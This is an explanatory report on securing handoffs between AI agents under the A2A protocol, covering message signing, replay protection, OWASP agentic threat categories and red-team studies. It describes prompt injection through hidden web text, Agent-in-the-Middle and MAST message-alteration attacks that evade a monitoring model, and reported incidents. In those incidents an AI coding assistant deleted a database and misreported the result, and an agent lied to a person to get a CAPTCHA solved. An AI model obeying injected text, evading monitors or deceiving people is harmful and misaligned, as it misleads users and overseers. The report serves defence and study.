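# Task tampering and intent deception between AI agents: protecting messages, results, task status and delegation

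## How AI agents hand work to one another

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans, calls tools and acts on a user's behalf. To book a trip, for example, the model picks a step, calls other software to carry it out, such as a search or a purchase, then reads the result and picks the next step. Companies increasingly connect these agents, so that the agent a person talks to passes part of the job to another agent, which a different company may have built and may run. This handover creates two security problems. In task tampering, someone alters an instruction, a result or a status update in transit. In intent deception, an agent declares one purpose to its partner and acts on another.

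A single agent with enough tools could do many of these jobs alone, but it usually lacks access to the necessary systems. An airline controls its fares and seats, a payment company can charge cards, and neither is likely to give an outsider's program direct access to its systems. Each can instead run its own agent and accept requests. An agent with a narrow job also needs fewer permissions and shorter instructions, and its owner can test or replace it without changing the rest of the system.

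### The protocol between them

Agents from different makers need an agreed format. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), engineers in supply chain and financial services kept writing custom code for each pairing of agents, and had to start again with every new vendor. Ten agents can make 45 pairings, each needing its own code. The Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol is an open standard that replaces this code with one shared way to find an agent, give it a task and collect the result.

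Google published A2A in April 2025 and donated it that June to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. IBM's rival protocol merged into A2A in August 2025, according to Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026). Version 1.0, the first stable specification, was frozen on 12 March 2026. The Agentic AI Foundation, formed within the Linux Foundation in December 2025, has overseen the protocol since 17 August 2026, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026). Version 1.0 still appears to be current, since the connector that the software company MuleSoft released on 2 November implements 1.0.0, according to its *A2A Connector Release Notes* (2026).

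Many organisations endorse A2A, but it is less clear how many use it. The Agentic AI Foundation counts more than 150 supporting organisations and names some large deployments, including Huawei's, which uses A2A between its phone assistant and the agents inside apps. The trade journalist Luís Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, reported that only 5 of 22 AI firms actually used it. Backing a standard takes little effort, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to use among AI firms, though it leaves out their customers.

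The foundation also hosts the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects an agent to tools and data. A2A connects an agent to another agent, and its designers assumed that neither can see the other's internal workings. According to Ghumare, the agent handing out the work gets a public description of the other agent, a task number and the states the task passes through, but not the other agent's tools, memory, model or internal plan. Nearly everything it knows about the work therefore comes from files or messages that the other agent wrote and that a third party may have relayed.

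### One order, step by step

Suppose a user asks a planning agent for a refundable flight from San Francisco to New York for under $400. The planning agent does not sell tickets, so it sends the order to a travel company's booking agent through a gateway, a program that routes requests between agents and applies its owner's rules to them. Once the booking agent has found a seat, it calls a payment agent to charge the card. Four programs, perhaps at four organisations, handle the user's request.

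A2A Protocol's *Key Concepts in A2A* distinguishes the client agent, which acts for the user and starts the exchange, from the remote agent, which takes on the task. Here, the planning agent is the client agent and the booking agent is the remote agent. An agent's role depends on the exchange, so the booking agent becomes the client agent when it hands work to the payment agent.

Before ordering anything, the planning agent has to find out what the booking agent offers. It fetches the booking agent's Agent Card, a public file in the structured text format JSON, from a fixed location on the agent's domain. (A registry, or a setting that a developer typed in, can supply the card instead.) Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference to the version 1.0 data types, lists the required fields:

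- a name, a description and a version number
- the addresses at which the agent answers, in order of preference, and the transport format for each
- optional capabilities, such as live updates
- the kinds of data the agent takes and returns
- its skills

The card can also state how a client must log in. A client chooses between agents largely by the skills listed on their cards, which are the agents' own descriptions of themselves. The reference describes skills as behaviours that an agent "is likely to succeed at", and Ghumare tells builders that the examples listed under a skill are "closer to product copy than to documentation". A booking agent's card may offer refundable fares even if the agent cannot or will not sell them.

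The planning agent then sends a message. Each message has an identifier that its sender makes up, a role (client or agent) and one or more parts. A part holds plain text, the raw bytes of a file, a link to a file, or structured data. So the order could travel as an English sentence or as a small record:

`{"from":"SFO","to":"JFK","max_price_usd":400,"refundable":true}`

A language model can process either. Ordinary software can check the record much more easily, for instance by refusing any fare above the maximum it lists.

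The booking agent may answer a trivial request with a message. For more substantial work, it opens a task with a unique ID, which the planning agent includes in later messages about the order. A second identifier, the context ID, groups related tasks, such as booking a flight and a hotel for the same trip. Each task is always in one of the nine states defined by version 1.0, which Ghumare sorts into active, interrupted and terminal states, plus a placeholder.

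| State | Kind | In the flight order |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | Active | The booking agent has acknowledged the order |
| Working | Active | It is searching fares or buying the ticket |
| Input required | Interrupted | It needs a travel date from the user |
| Auth required | Interrupted | It needs a login or an approval to go on |
| Completed | Terminal | It reports success |
| Failed | Terminal | The search or purchase ended in an error |
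| Canceled | Terminal | The order ended early, before completion |
| Rejected | Terminal | The booking agent declined the order, at the start or later |
| Unspecified | Placeholder | The state is unknown |

Descriptions of A2A from 2025 may show fewer task states. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0* lists rejected, auth required and unspecified among the states added.

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* gives a similar example. A client asks for a flight without naming a route. The agent moves the task to "input required" and asks where the user wants to fly from and to, and the client answers under the same task ID. A client can also ask to cancel the task, but success isn't guaranteed, since the booking agent may already have bought the ticket.

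A task that has reached a terminal state cannot be reopened. If the user wants a different flight after the purchase, the planning agent has to open a new task in the same context and refer back to the old one. A2A Protocol's *Life of a Task* gives traceability as the reason for this rule. Each result belongs to one request, so nobody has to work out which version of a reopened task produced it.

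By default, the call that sends the message waits until the task reaches a terminal or interrupted state. This doesn't suit a task that takes twenty minutes, so a client can ask for an immediate reply and then follow the task by polling regularly for its current state, holding a connection open to receive updates as they happen, or registering a web address to which the booking agent posts each change. The notes that accompany status changes, such as "still comparing fares", may be lost if a client disconnects and reconnects, and the A2A Protocol specification forbids relying on messages to deliver critical information.

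Agents return results in a separate container called an artifact. Once the booking agent has a ticket, it attaches an artifact, such as a PDF itinerary with a record of the price and fare rules, and changes the task's state to "completed". The planning agent reads the artifact and tells the user that the flight is booked, but it has seen only the state label and the file, not the search, the payment or the airline's reservation system.

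The booking agent may know very little about the user. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, Rachel Neriya Schifter describes how the cloud data company Eon moved three specialist agents out of its assistant and made them reachable through A2A. The team did not need a separate interface for each agent, and Schifter would choose the protocol again. But it did not carry the identity of the person asking, or enough information about where an answer came from for a second person to check it.

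### Hashes, keys and signatures

Suppose somebody between the two agents changes 400 to 900 in the order. The record is still well formed, so the booking agent cannot tell from the content that anything is wrong. The planning agent needs integrity, meaning that the data arrive as their author issued them, and authentication, meaning that the reader can establish who the author was. Cryptography has several tools for this, which differ mostly in who can check the result and who could have faked it.

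A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, called the digest. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits. The same order always yields the same digest, and the order with 900 in it yields one that looks unrelated. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 digest, so comparing digests is as good as comparing the orders themselves. But a hash alone offers little protection, because it uses no secret and whoever changes the order can replace the old digest with a new one. It helps only if the original digest reaches the booking agent by a route the attacker does not control.

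A message authentication code adds a secret. The planning agent and the booking agent agree on a key *k* beforehand, and the planning agent sends the order *m* with a tag:

*t* = MAC(*k*, *m*)

The booking agent recomputes the tag from the order it received and compares it with the tag that came with the order. The person who wrote 900 cannot produce a matching tag without *k*. The method is fast and suits two parties who trust each other, but both hold the same key. If they later disagree about the price limit, the tag cannot prove to an outsider who wrote the order, because the booking agent could have written and tagged it itself. The payment agent would also need *k* to check the order, and could then forge orders too.

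Digital signatures remove the shared secret. The planning agent holds a private key *sk*, which it shows to nobody, and publishes a matching public key *pk*. It signs the order, and anyone with the public key can check the signature:

*s* = Sign(*sk*, *m*)

Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*) = true or false

The booking agent, the payment agent and an auditor a year later can all check the signature, but none of them can forge one in the planning agent's name. They need some reason to think that *pk* belongs to the planning agent, usually a certificate from an authority they already trust. A valid signature shows only that somebody with the private key signed exactly these bytes, not that the user wanted this flight or that the contents are true.

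Because a signature covers exact bytes, it can fail even when nobody has attacked the message. A program that reads the order and writes it out again may put `refundable` before `from`, or add a space after each colon. The order still means the same thing, but its bytes and therefore its digest have changed, so the signature fails. A gateway that reads and rewrites JSON can cause this routinely. Canonicalization prevents it by having the signer and verifier each convert the data to one fixed form before they compute anything, with the fields in a set order, no optional spaces and one way of writing each number.

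The fixed form also has to cover less obvious cases, such as default values. If `false` is the default, much software will treat an order with `"refundable":false` the same as one that omits the field, but their bytes differ. The same problem affects Agent Cards in the A2A Protocol specification, version 1.0 of which defines an optional signature for them. Under the specification, implementations track whether the author set a field explicitly or omitted it, so that a verifier can rebuild the card exactly as it was signed.

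None of this stops an attacker from recording the signed order on Monday and sending it again on Tuesday, when the signature will still be valid. If the booking agent acts on the repeated order, the user ends up with two tickets. Protection against this is called freshness, the property that a message belongs to the current exchange. The planning agent can include an expiry time and a random number that it never reuses, and the booking agent can keep a list of the numbers it has seen. Both values must be part of the signed data, or the attacker could change them. Repeats can also be innocent. A client that gets no answer may resend its message, and A2A clients may receive duplicate notifications about task changes. The receiver should act only once in either case. The A2A specification allows, but does not require, an agent to use the message identifier to detect duplicates.

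Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the protection that the "s" in "https" refers to. When the planning agent connects to the gateway, the gateway presents a certificate confirming that its public key belongs to it, and the two sides agree on temporary secret keys. They then encrypt everything they exchange and attach a check value to each piece. An eavesdropper sees scrambled data, and the check fails if anyone alters or repeats a piece within the connection. A2A requires encrypted connections in production. In ordinary TLS, only the server proves its identity with a certificate, and the client logs in another way, such as with an access token. A2A also supports mutual TLS, in which both sides present certificates.

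TLS protects one network connection at a time, and the flight order crosses several. The planning agent sends the order over one connection to the gateway, which decrypts it and sends it over another to the booking agent. The booking agent's TLS software can confirm that the order hasn't changed since the gateway sent it, but can't detect that the gateway itself changed the figure to 900. TLS also doesn't protect the order while it is stored, for instance in a queue or log. A signature on the order itself can protect it across connections and in storage, provided that every system handling the order keeps the signature attached and the booking agent checks it.

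### Prompt injection

A language model can go wrong even when nobody has changed its data, because it receives its instructions and its material as one long run of text. That text can include the developer's rules, the user's request and a web page that the agent has just opened. Developers mark the boundaries between these parts and train models to respect them, but the model has no hard barrier like the one between a program and the file it is reading. In prompt injection, someone exploits this by placing text in an agent's input that the agent follows as though it were an instruction.

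In the flight order, the booking agent might read a fare page where someone has hidden a sentence telling AI agents to prefer a certain nonrefundable ticket. A human customer would not see the sentence or would dismiss it, but the model may follow it. The injected text can then reach the planning agent, which is also a language model, because whatever the booking agent writes into a message or an artifact becomes the planning agent's input.

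Signatures and TLS do not detect this. The fare page arrived over a secure connection exactly as its author wrote it, and the booking agent's reply to the planning agent can carry a valid signature.

### Where an adversary can stand

An attack on the flight order can come from four positions, and a protection that works against one may be useless against another.

An outsider on the network controls part of the path between two programs, such as a router or a wireless access point, but has no account with either program. The outsider can read, rewrite or replay the order if the traffic is unprotected. TLS limits the outsider to delaying or blocking traffic and seeing who talks to whom, as long as the client checks the server's certificate. Without that check, the outsider can pose as the gateway. The A2A Protocol specification says that clients "should" check the certificate, which in standards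 means that the check is strongly recommended but not required.

The gateway is in a far better position to interfere because it is an authenticated intermediary. It has valid credentials, the systems on either side expect messages from it, and it handles the order in readable form between one TLS connection and the next. Whoever controls it, whether the operator, a rogue employee or an intruder with the right password, can raise the price limit, delete "refundable", or report a failed booking as completed. If the planning agent signs the order and the booking agent requires a valid signature, the booking agent can detect changes to the order. Whoever controls the gateway can still withhold the order, because a signature does not guarantee delivery.

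A dishonest peer can deceive other agents without altering anything. Suppose the booking agent's operator advertises the cheapest refundable fares on the Agent Card but has built the agent to steer customers towards whichever airline pays the highest commission. The card is authentic, the messages arrive intact, and every signature is valid, so checking them would not reveal the deception. Signatures are useful mostly afterwards, because they make it hard for the operator to deny what its agent declared.

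Injected text can also mislead an honest peer. The booking agent's operator means well, its keys are safe and its software is unmodified, but the model has read the doctored fare page and followed its instructions. The attacker needs no place on the network path and no credentials with any of the four programs, only a way to put text where an agent will read it. The planning agent asked for a refundable ticket and got a nonrefundable one, which can look just like dishonesty. Dropping the supplier deals with a dishonest operator but does little about injected text, which may well mislead the next supplier's agent when it opens the same page.

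Attackers can also move between these positions or hold more than one. An outsider who steals the gateway's credentials becomes an authenticated intermediary. If the gateway uses a language model, for example to choose which booking agent gets each order, injected text can also cause it to rewrite or misdirect orders it is authorized to handle, even when the company running it is honest.

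## What counts as task tampering and as intent deception

A user can get the wrong ticket because someone changed the order, because the booking agent's operator built the agent to ignore such orders, or because a model made a mistake. To tell these cases apart, we need more precise definitions of task tampering and intent deception than the everyday ones.

### The definitions

Task tampering is the unauthorised alteration of an instruction, result or status update after its author has issued it. If the planning agent writes $4,000 instead of $400, the order is wrong but nobody has tampered with it. Later changes are often legitimate, such as when a gateway converts a date to another format or, with the agreement of the planning agent's owner, shortens a long order. The definition depends on permission rather than motive, so a gateway that is only allowed to forward orders tampers with any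 order it edits, even if its operator meant well.

Withholding an order or sending it twice falls just outside the definition because neither changes the order itself, though either can hurt the user as much as an edit.

Intent deception occurs when an agent declares one purpose or capability to a peer but acts on another. The agent may make the declaration on its Agent Card or in a message. For instance, a booking agent might say it needs a traveller's date of birth to check youth fares, then pass it to an advertiser. The deception can be identified without settling whether a program can have intentions, by comparing the declaration with evidence such as the operator's instructions to the model, the commission that the code maximises, or a steady pattern in the agent's choices.

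The mismatch also has to come from the declaring side. If an operator sincerely advertises that its agent compares all airlines, but the connection to one airline has broken, the advertisement is false because of an honest error. A model that picked up a bias towards one airline in training, without its operator's knowledge, is harder to classify. If the agent also gives false reasons for its choices, this seems to be deception. Otherwise the bias looks more like a defect.

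### What resembles them

Accidental loss in summarising happens when a program with permission to shorten a message leaves out something important. The omission may harm the user, but the program was doing its assigned job, though badly.

In an honest error, the agent receives the right order, tries to carry it out and fails, perhaps because the model misreads a fare rule. Such errors can spread to other agents. *Agentic AI* (2025), a catalogue of threats from the security non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), describes an agent that mistakes a suspicious transaction for a legitimate one. Other agents then validate the mistake and act on it.

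Impersonation, a false claim about who somebody is, differs from both task tampering and intent deception. An impostor who writes a new order in the planning agent's name hasn't tampered with anything, because there was no original order to alter. Intent deception is a false claim about what an agent does or wants, so a booking agent can deceive its clients while using its real name.

Prompt injection can cause several of these problems. For instance, if it leads a gateway's model to edit an order, the result is task tampering. The threat that OWASP's catalogue calls Intent Breaking and Goal Manipulation (T6) concerns attackers who redirect an agent's goals, which is different from intent deception despite the similar name.

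In collusion, at least two parties secretly cooperate against someone who relies on their independence. For example, the booking agent and the payment agent might split an inflated fare. Collusion usually involves deception, and it also involves tampering if the gateway takes part. But two booking agents could settle on the same high price without altering a message or misstating how they set prices.

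### Four versions of the flight order

In the cases below, the planning agent signs its order and the booking agent normally insists on a valid signature from the planning agent.

| What happened | What changed | Who caused it | Could a signature check notice? | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gateway drops "refundable" to save space | The order | The gateway | Yes, unless the booking agent accepts a shortened version signed by the gateway | Accidental loss if the gateway had permission to shorten orders, otherwise task tampering |
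| The gateway changes $400 to $4,000 | The order | The gateway's operator or an intruder | Yes | Task tampering |
| An honest booking agent obeys text injected into a fare page | The booking agent's plan, but not the order | Whoever wrote the text | No | Prompt injection |
| A booking agent advertises neutrality but favours one airline | No message | The booking agent's operator | No | Intent deception |

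The signature check fails in both gateway cases, so it cannot distinguish the change made to save space from the one made to commit fraud. The failed check shows the booking agent that the order has changed, but not whether the gateway's operator, an intruder or a software bug changed it.

If the gateway needs to shorten orders, its designers may let it sign its own versions. The booking agent then sees a valid signature on an order that no longer contains "refundable". Encrypted connections don't solve this either. *Security Analysis of Multi-agents Secure* (Zhang, 2026), a working document for internet standards, points out that existing internet protocols keep messages confidential and authenticate the endpoints, but were not designed to address trust in intermediaries.

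The injected fare page is the hardest of the four to classify. The operator honestly promised in the booking agent's card that the agent would follow the client's order, and an outsider caused the breach. The planning agent could still reasonably be considered deceived, because the booking agent did something else. The case is even less clear if the injected text also makes the booking agent report a refundable ticket. OWASP classifies a similar example as deceptive behaviour, in which an attacker uses injected text to make an office assistant send out private data while giving the user the email summary they asked for. It seems more accurate to attribute the deception to the attacker.

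A single ticket is weak evidence that the booking agent is biased, because the favoured airline may have had the best fare that day. The planning agent's owner would need many orders, and fare data from another source, to see a pattern.

### Where OWASP's lists place them

OWASP's catalogue numbers its threats from T1 to T17. On 9 December 2025, OWASP (2025) also released a shorter list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026, numbered ASI01 to ASI10. ASI stands for Agentic Security Initiative, the OWASP group behind both lists. Neither list has a category called task tampering or intent deception, and each notion is spread over several categories.

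| Problem | Threat catalogue | Top 10 | Relation to the two notions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered or forged messages | T12, T16 | ASI07 | Includes task tampering |
| False identity | T9 | ASI03, ASI07 | Can be a means to either |
| Misleading descriptions of tools or agents | T16 | ASI04 | Overlaps with intent deception |
| Malicious, compromised or deceptive agents | T7, T13 | ASI10 | Overlaps with intent deception |
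| Abuse of delegation | T14 | ASI03 | Can follow from either |
| Missing records | T8 | No separate category | Makes both hard to prove |
| Failures that spread | T5 | ASI08 | Can result from either |

In the Top 10, Insecure Inter-Agent Communication (ASI07) is the closest category to task tampering. Sotiropoulos (2026), the list's co-lead, attributes it in *Agentic Security* to a lack of encryption, authentication or "semantic validation", which checks what a message means as well as where it came from. Attackers can then alter messages, replay old ones or redirect agents' goals. In his example, an attacker copies a real agent's description and uses it to register a fake peer. The other agents accept the fake peer and send it their coordination messages, which the attacker can read or change. ASI07 therefore includes impersonation and replay as well as tampering.

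NHI Mgmt Group's *Complete Guide to the 2026 OWASP Top 10 Risks For Agentic Applications* lists these protections for ASI07:

- encrypted connections on which both agents prove their identity
- hashes and digital signatures on messages
- random numbers, timestamps and task-specific tokens against replay
- registries that verify agents' identities and hold signed descriptions
- a fixed protocol, so that a peer cannot push the connection down to a weaker one
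- strict, versioned message formats, so that agents reject malformed messages or ones from another context

Signatures protect a message's integrity but don't ensure that agents interpret it the same way, although NHI Mgmt Group, which sells security training, credits them with protecting meaning too. In a training scenario in *Insecure Inter-Agent Communication*, from the security company Snyk, a coordinating agent ignores a priority value that it doesn't recognise, while a worker agent cleans up the same value and treats the task as critical. A valid signature would not have helped, because both agents received exactly what the sender wrote. A flight order with a price limit of 400 and no currency could cause similar trouble if one agent took it for dollars and the other for pounds. Snyk recommends that agents share one parser, the code that interprets a message's fields, and reject anything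 ambiguous.

Agent Communication Poisoning (T12) is broader than tampering. It covers any manipulation of the channels between agents that spreads false information or disrupts their work, including delays and false data planted gradually. In OWASP's example, an attacker exploits badly configured communication in an expense system to generate fake reconciliation reports that hide unauthorised withdrawals. OWASP recommends cryptographic message authentication, message validation rules, monitoring for anomalies, and agreement among several agents before critical decisions. Message authentication does little to stop false data from an agent with valid credentials. Agreement helps only if the agents have independent information, since three booking agents that have read the same doctored fare page may well agree on the same false information.

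Insecure Inter-Agent Protocol Abuse (T16) covers flaws in protocols such as A2A and MCP, or in the software that implements them. In one scenario, a malicious agent exploits missing checks in an A2A exchange to approve a deletion the user never intended. In another, attackers send messages that imitate a protocol transition, which in the flight order might be a forged "completed" status. A third is closer to intent deception, because a misleading description in a shared registry leads an agent to call a tool under false assumptions. OWASP recommends strong authentication between agents, encryption, logging, validation of all protocol data (including tool descriptions), and tight limits on what one agent may delegate to another.

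Identity Spoofing and Impersonation (T9) includes the theft of an agent's lasting identity. OWASP describes an attacker who finds a long-lived access token in badly configured cloud storage and uses it to act as the agent across a company's services. If the attacker steals a signing key instead, forged orders will carry valid signatures. OWASP therefore recommends combining identity checks with minimal permissions, short-lived credentials and a second model that monitors the agent for departures from its usual behaviour.

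In Identity and Privilege Abuse (ASI03), an agent gets more authority than it should have. Sotiropoulos describes a coding assistant whose powerful access token leaks to a lower-level agent when it hands over a task. An attacker then asks the lower-level agent to delete a private code repository, and the token lets it comply. This attack works without anyone altering a message. The category overlaps with task tampering in one of NHI Mgmt Group's scenarios, where finance agents approve transfers because another agent forwarded forged internal instructions. The guide recommends checking authority at every step of a job, not only at the start.

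Human Attacks on Multi-Agent Systems (T14) covers attacks by people who exploit the trust between agents. For example, an attacker might pass a request back and forth between agents until the system grants extra access as if someone had already validated the request. OWASP recommends restricting delegation, authenticating agents to each other, monitoring their behaviour and dividing tasks so that access to one agent doesn't give access to the rest.

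Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities (ASI04) covers the outside components that an agent loads while it runs, such as tools, prompts, Agent Cards and other agents. NHI Mgmt Group's guide includes scenarios in which fake agents advertise inflated capabilities to attract work. This is intent deception, although the guide doesn't call it that. The guide recommends signed manifests (lists of components and their properties), a list of approved suppliers, and testing each component in isolation before using it for real work. Testing is probably the most effective of these against false claims, because a dishonest supplier can sign its manifest too.

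Rogue Agents in Multi-Agent Systems (T13) are malicious or compromised agents that operate outside normal monitoring. OWASP includes "infectious backdoors", where one agent's output contains malicious logic that other agents take in and pass on. OWASP wrote that, as of December 2025, there was no cryptographic way to attest a language model, so it recommends controlled hosting, limits on autonomy, deliberate attack tests and continuous monitoring of inputs and outputs.

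The Top 10 has a separate Rogue Agents category (ASI10), which in Sotiropoulos's version includes agents that collude. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* defines it more narrowly, as drifting or compromised agents that cause harm beyond their intended scope. The biased booking agent doesn't fit this description well, because it hasn't drifted or been compromised and does what its operator intended. Companies that watch only for changes in an agent's behaviour could miss one that has favoured the same airline since its first day. NHI Mgmt Group's other recommendations for ASI10 include agents that check their peers' actions, tamper-proof logs, and a fast way to revoke credentials.

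OWASP's threat table describes Misaligned and Deceptive Behaviours (T7) as agents developing harmful strategies "without direct malicious input", but a later description also includes attackers who use prompt injection. Several of the scenarios involve deceiving people or breaking rules. In one, an agent falsely claimed a vision impairment to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots. A false declaration to another agent would fit this category, but the category is much broader. OWASP suggests training models to refuse harmful tasks, having people confirm risky actions, and checking for inconsistencies between an agent's outputs and its expected reasoning. It describes the threat as "at an early stage".

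Repudiation and Untraceability (T8) means nobody can reconstruct what an agent did because the logs are missing or incomplete. If the gateway records only that it forwarded an order, an investigator cannot tell whether the gateway deleted "refundable" from the order or the booking agent ignored it. OWASP recommends detailed, signed logs that are protected against later changes.

Cascading Failures (ASI08) describes how one fault spreads through connected agents, whatever its cause. In Sotiropoulos's example, a security agent mistakes harmless traffic for an attack, and other agents then shut down parts of the network. In the flight order, a false "completed" status could lead the planning agent to book a nonrefundable hotel for a trip with no flight. NHI Mgmt Group recommends isolating agents from one another and adding automatic stops for runaway workflows.

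### How much evidence lies behind the lists

According to OWASP, more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners contributed to the Top 10, drawing on known incidents. The list reflects their judgement of which risks matter most. ASI07's place in it does not show how often attackers alter messages, because measuring that would require counting exchanges between agents and how many of them went wrong.

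There is little public evidence of altered messages in particular. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario write that forged messages between agents "misdirected entire clusters" and that the ten risks are not theoretical. They name example incidents for six categories, but none for ASI07, ASI03 or ASI08.

OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance*, version 2.01, came out in 2026 and had more incidents to draw on. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, the report links software flaws, vendor warnings and breach reports to nearly every category of risk. Of the cases in the article, the closest to intent deception is postmark-mcp, a package that connected agents to an email service. Its publisher released fifteen clean versions before adding a line that sent data elsewhere.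 But the package was a tool, not an agent dealing with a peer. Attackers can also take control of a legitimate intermediary. In March 2026, they put a backdoor into LiteLLM, a gateway between agents and language models, and users downloaded the package nearly 47,000 times in three hours.

In another case, which involved no attacker, a coding assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database in 2025 despite instructions to change nothing, invented thousands of records and falsely reported that nobody could restore the data. The assistant misled its user about a result, whereas intent deception concerns what an agent declares to a peer.

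None of the incidents that Help Net Security describes involved an altered message between two agents. Such attacks may be rare, but the data also come largely from other settings (28 of the 53 projects that OWASP tracks are coding agents), and poor logs could hide some cases.

Researchers can also test the protocols directly. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (Louck, Stulman and Dvir, 2025) tested implementations of two agent protocols, CORAL and ACP, for 14 kinds of vulnerability and compared the results with an assessment of A2A based on published literature. Such tests can show which weaknesses exist, but not how often attackers exploit them.

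## Protecting messages from alteration on the way

Public incident reports describe almost no cases of altered messages between agents, so most evidence of the damage such messages can do comes from experiments. Researchers act as a hostile gateway, rewrite some messages, and count how often the agents produce what the attacker wanted.

### How agents react to altered messages

In *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks*, He, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested an attack they call Agent-in-the-Middle, in which an adversary controls the messages sent to one agent in a group. The adversary, a language model, knew the group's task but not how the group was organised, and it could not alter the agents, their tools or any other messages. Most tests used groups of three to six agents, built with the AutoGen and Camel frameworks and running on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

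The groups answered multiple-choice questions in biology and physics and wrote short programs. On the questions, the adversary tried to change the answer to a different letter and succeeded 41% to 93% of the time, depending on the subject, framework and arrangement of the agents. On the programs, it tried to add a function that scans the names of users' files and succeeded 73% to 99% of the time. The other agents may have accepted the extra function more readily because the program still worked. When the adversary only tried to make the group refuse to work, it succeeded 64% to 99% of the time.

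The adversary's success depended on how the agents were arranged. When three AutoGen agents worked in a chain, each reading only the previous one's message, the adversary changed 93% of the biology answers. When all three could talk to one another, it changed 44%, perhaps because the other agents had a chance to object. But when the adversary rewrote messages to the last agent to speak instead of the second, the rate rose to 95%. The flight order also travels down a chain, from the planning agent through the gateway and the booking agent to the payment agent, so the later agents have little chance to find out what the user originally wanted.

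MetaGPT and ChatDev are more elaborate systems, in which agents play the staff of a software company. In MetaGPT, the added function reached the final program in at least 76% of tasks, whichever agent's messages the adversary rewrote. In ChatDev, it reached the final program in 45% to 69% of tasks when the adversary rewrote messages to the chief technology officer or the programmer, and in none when the target was the chief executive or the chief product officer. He and colleagues attribute ChatDev's lower rates to its rules, which fix the goal and expected output of every phase. But the chief executive and chief product officer also take no direct part in writing code, which may explain much of the difference.

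A careful attacker can also make edits that are hard to notice. *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes MAST, a system that spreads small changes over several rounds of messages and keeps each altered message close to the original in meaning and wording. In tests, the attacker controlled some of the links between agents running on Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, and achieved its goal in 72% to 95% of cases across six sets of tasks. The same model screened every message for malicious content and for whether it suited its sender and the task. MAST scored 68 to 83 out of 100 for avoiding detection, compared with 12 to 49 for the Agent-in-the-Middle attack in the same tests.

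MAST's success rates are somewhat generous because it chose its own goal for each task, and Yan and colleagues counted a success whenever that goal appeared in the final output. An attacker who needs a specific change, such as turning $400 into $900, has less freedom.

Both studies used models that were common in 2025, and the rates would probably differ on newer ones. He and colleagues found that groups running stronger models resisted better, but that a stronger adversary succeeded more often. For *MIRROR* (2026), Lun, Kolte and colleagues rebuilt the Agent-in-the-Middle attack from its published description and tried it on other models. AutoGen groups running Google's Gemma 4, released in April 2026, produced the attacker's code in every programming task. MetaGPT groups running Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 90% or 100% of tasks, depending on the test set. On multiple-choice questions, the attack's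 success rate against Camel groups ranged from 1.4% to 89.8%. The weakness therefore persisted in models newer than GPT-4o, though neither newer model was among the strongest available by the time of the study.

All three experiments gave the adversary access to the messages from the start, so they measure the damage an altered message can do, not how hard it is to alter one. Yan and colleagues point out that frameworks such as AutoGen and MetaGPT mostly run agents inside ordinary program code, where messages pass through function calls, and an attacker would first have to break into that program. The risk is greater when the agents belong to different companies and their messages pass through other people's systems. In that setting, it would be unwise to rely on the receiving model to notice an altered message, since ordinary software can check whether a message has changed without understanding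 it.

### Signing the flight order step by step

Suppose the booking agent has opened a task for the trip, and the planning agent now sends it the details. The planning agent's software first writes the order in canonical form. The JSON Canonicalization Scheme, which A2A uses for Agent Cards, puts the fields in alphabetical order:

`{"from":"SFO","max_price_usd":400,"refundable":true,"to":"JFK"}`

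This step doesn't catch any attack. It only prevents false alarms.

The software then places the order in a larger record that ties it to one exchange. (The line breaks are only for readability, and a real one-time value would be longer.)

```
{"expires":"2026-12-05T18:05:00Z",
 "once":"9f2c61e0",
 "order":{"from":"SFO","max_price_usd":400,"refundable":true,"to":"JFK"},
 "recipient":"booking.example",
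 "sender":"planner.example",
 "task":"trip-204"}
```

Finally, it signs the whole record with the planning agent's private key *sk*:

*s* = Sign(*sk*, C(*order*, *sender*, *recipient*, *task*, *n*, *expiry*))

Here C stands for canonicalization and *n* for the one-time value. In A2A, the remote agent creates the task identifier when it opens the task. The first message about a trip therefore can't include one, so the planning agent has to rely on the recipient and the one-time value instead. A2A's message identifier can serve as the one-time value if it is random and the signature covers it.

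When the record arrives, the booking agent's software makes four checks before the model sees the order:

1. It looks up the planning agent's public key in its own records, or fetches it from an address that it already trusts.
2. It puts the record into canonical form and checks the signature with that key.
3. It confirms that the record names this booking agent and a task belonging to this client, and that the expiry time has not passed.
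4. It looks for the one-time value in its list of used values. If the value is new, the software adds it to the list and passes on the order.

The software has to check the signature before it records the one-time value, or anybody could use up a value before the genuine order arrived. It also has to record the value at the moment it accepts the order, or two copies that arrive together might both get through. After the expiry time it can delete the value, since the third check will reject any later copy. If a repeat isn't an attack, the booking agent can resend its earlier reply.

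| What somebody does to the order | What catches it |
|---|---|
| Changes $400 to $900, or deletes "refundable" | The signature check |
| Writes a new order and signs it with a different key | The lookup of the planning agent's known key |
| Moves a signed "yes, buy it" from a cheap trip to an expensive one | The task identifier |
| Forwards the order to a different booking agent | The recipient field |
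| Sends the order twice | The one-time value |
| Holds the order back and delivers it the next day | The expiry time |
| Removes the signature | A rule that rejects unsigned orders |
| Discards the order | None of these checks |

The rule against unsigned orders is easy to neglect. If the booking agent still accepts unsigned orders from clients that haven't adopted signatures, a gateway can remove an order's signature and then change anything in it. If the gateway discards the order, the booking agent has nothing to check, but the planning agent can tell that something went wrong if it sets a deadline for a signed acknowledgement and none arrives in time.

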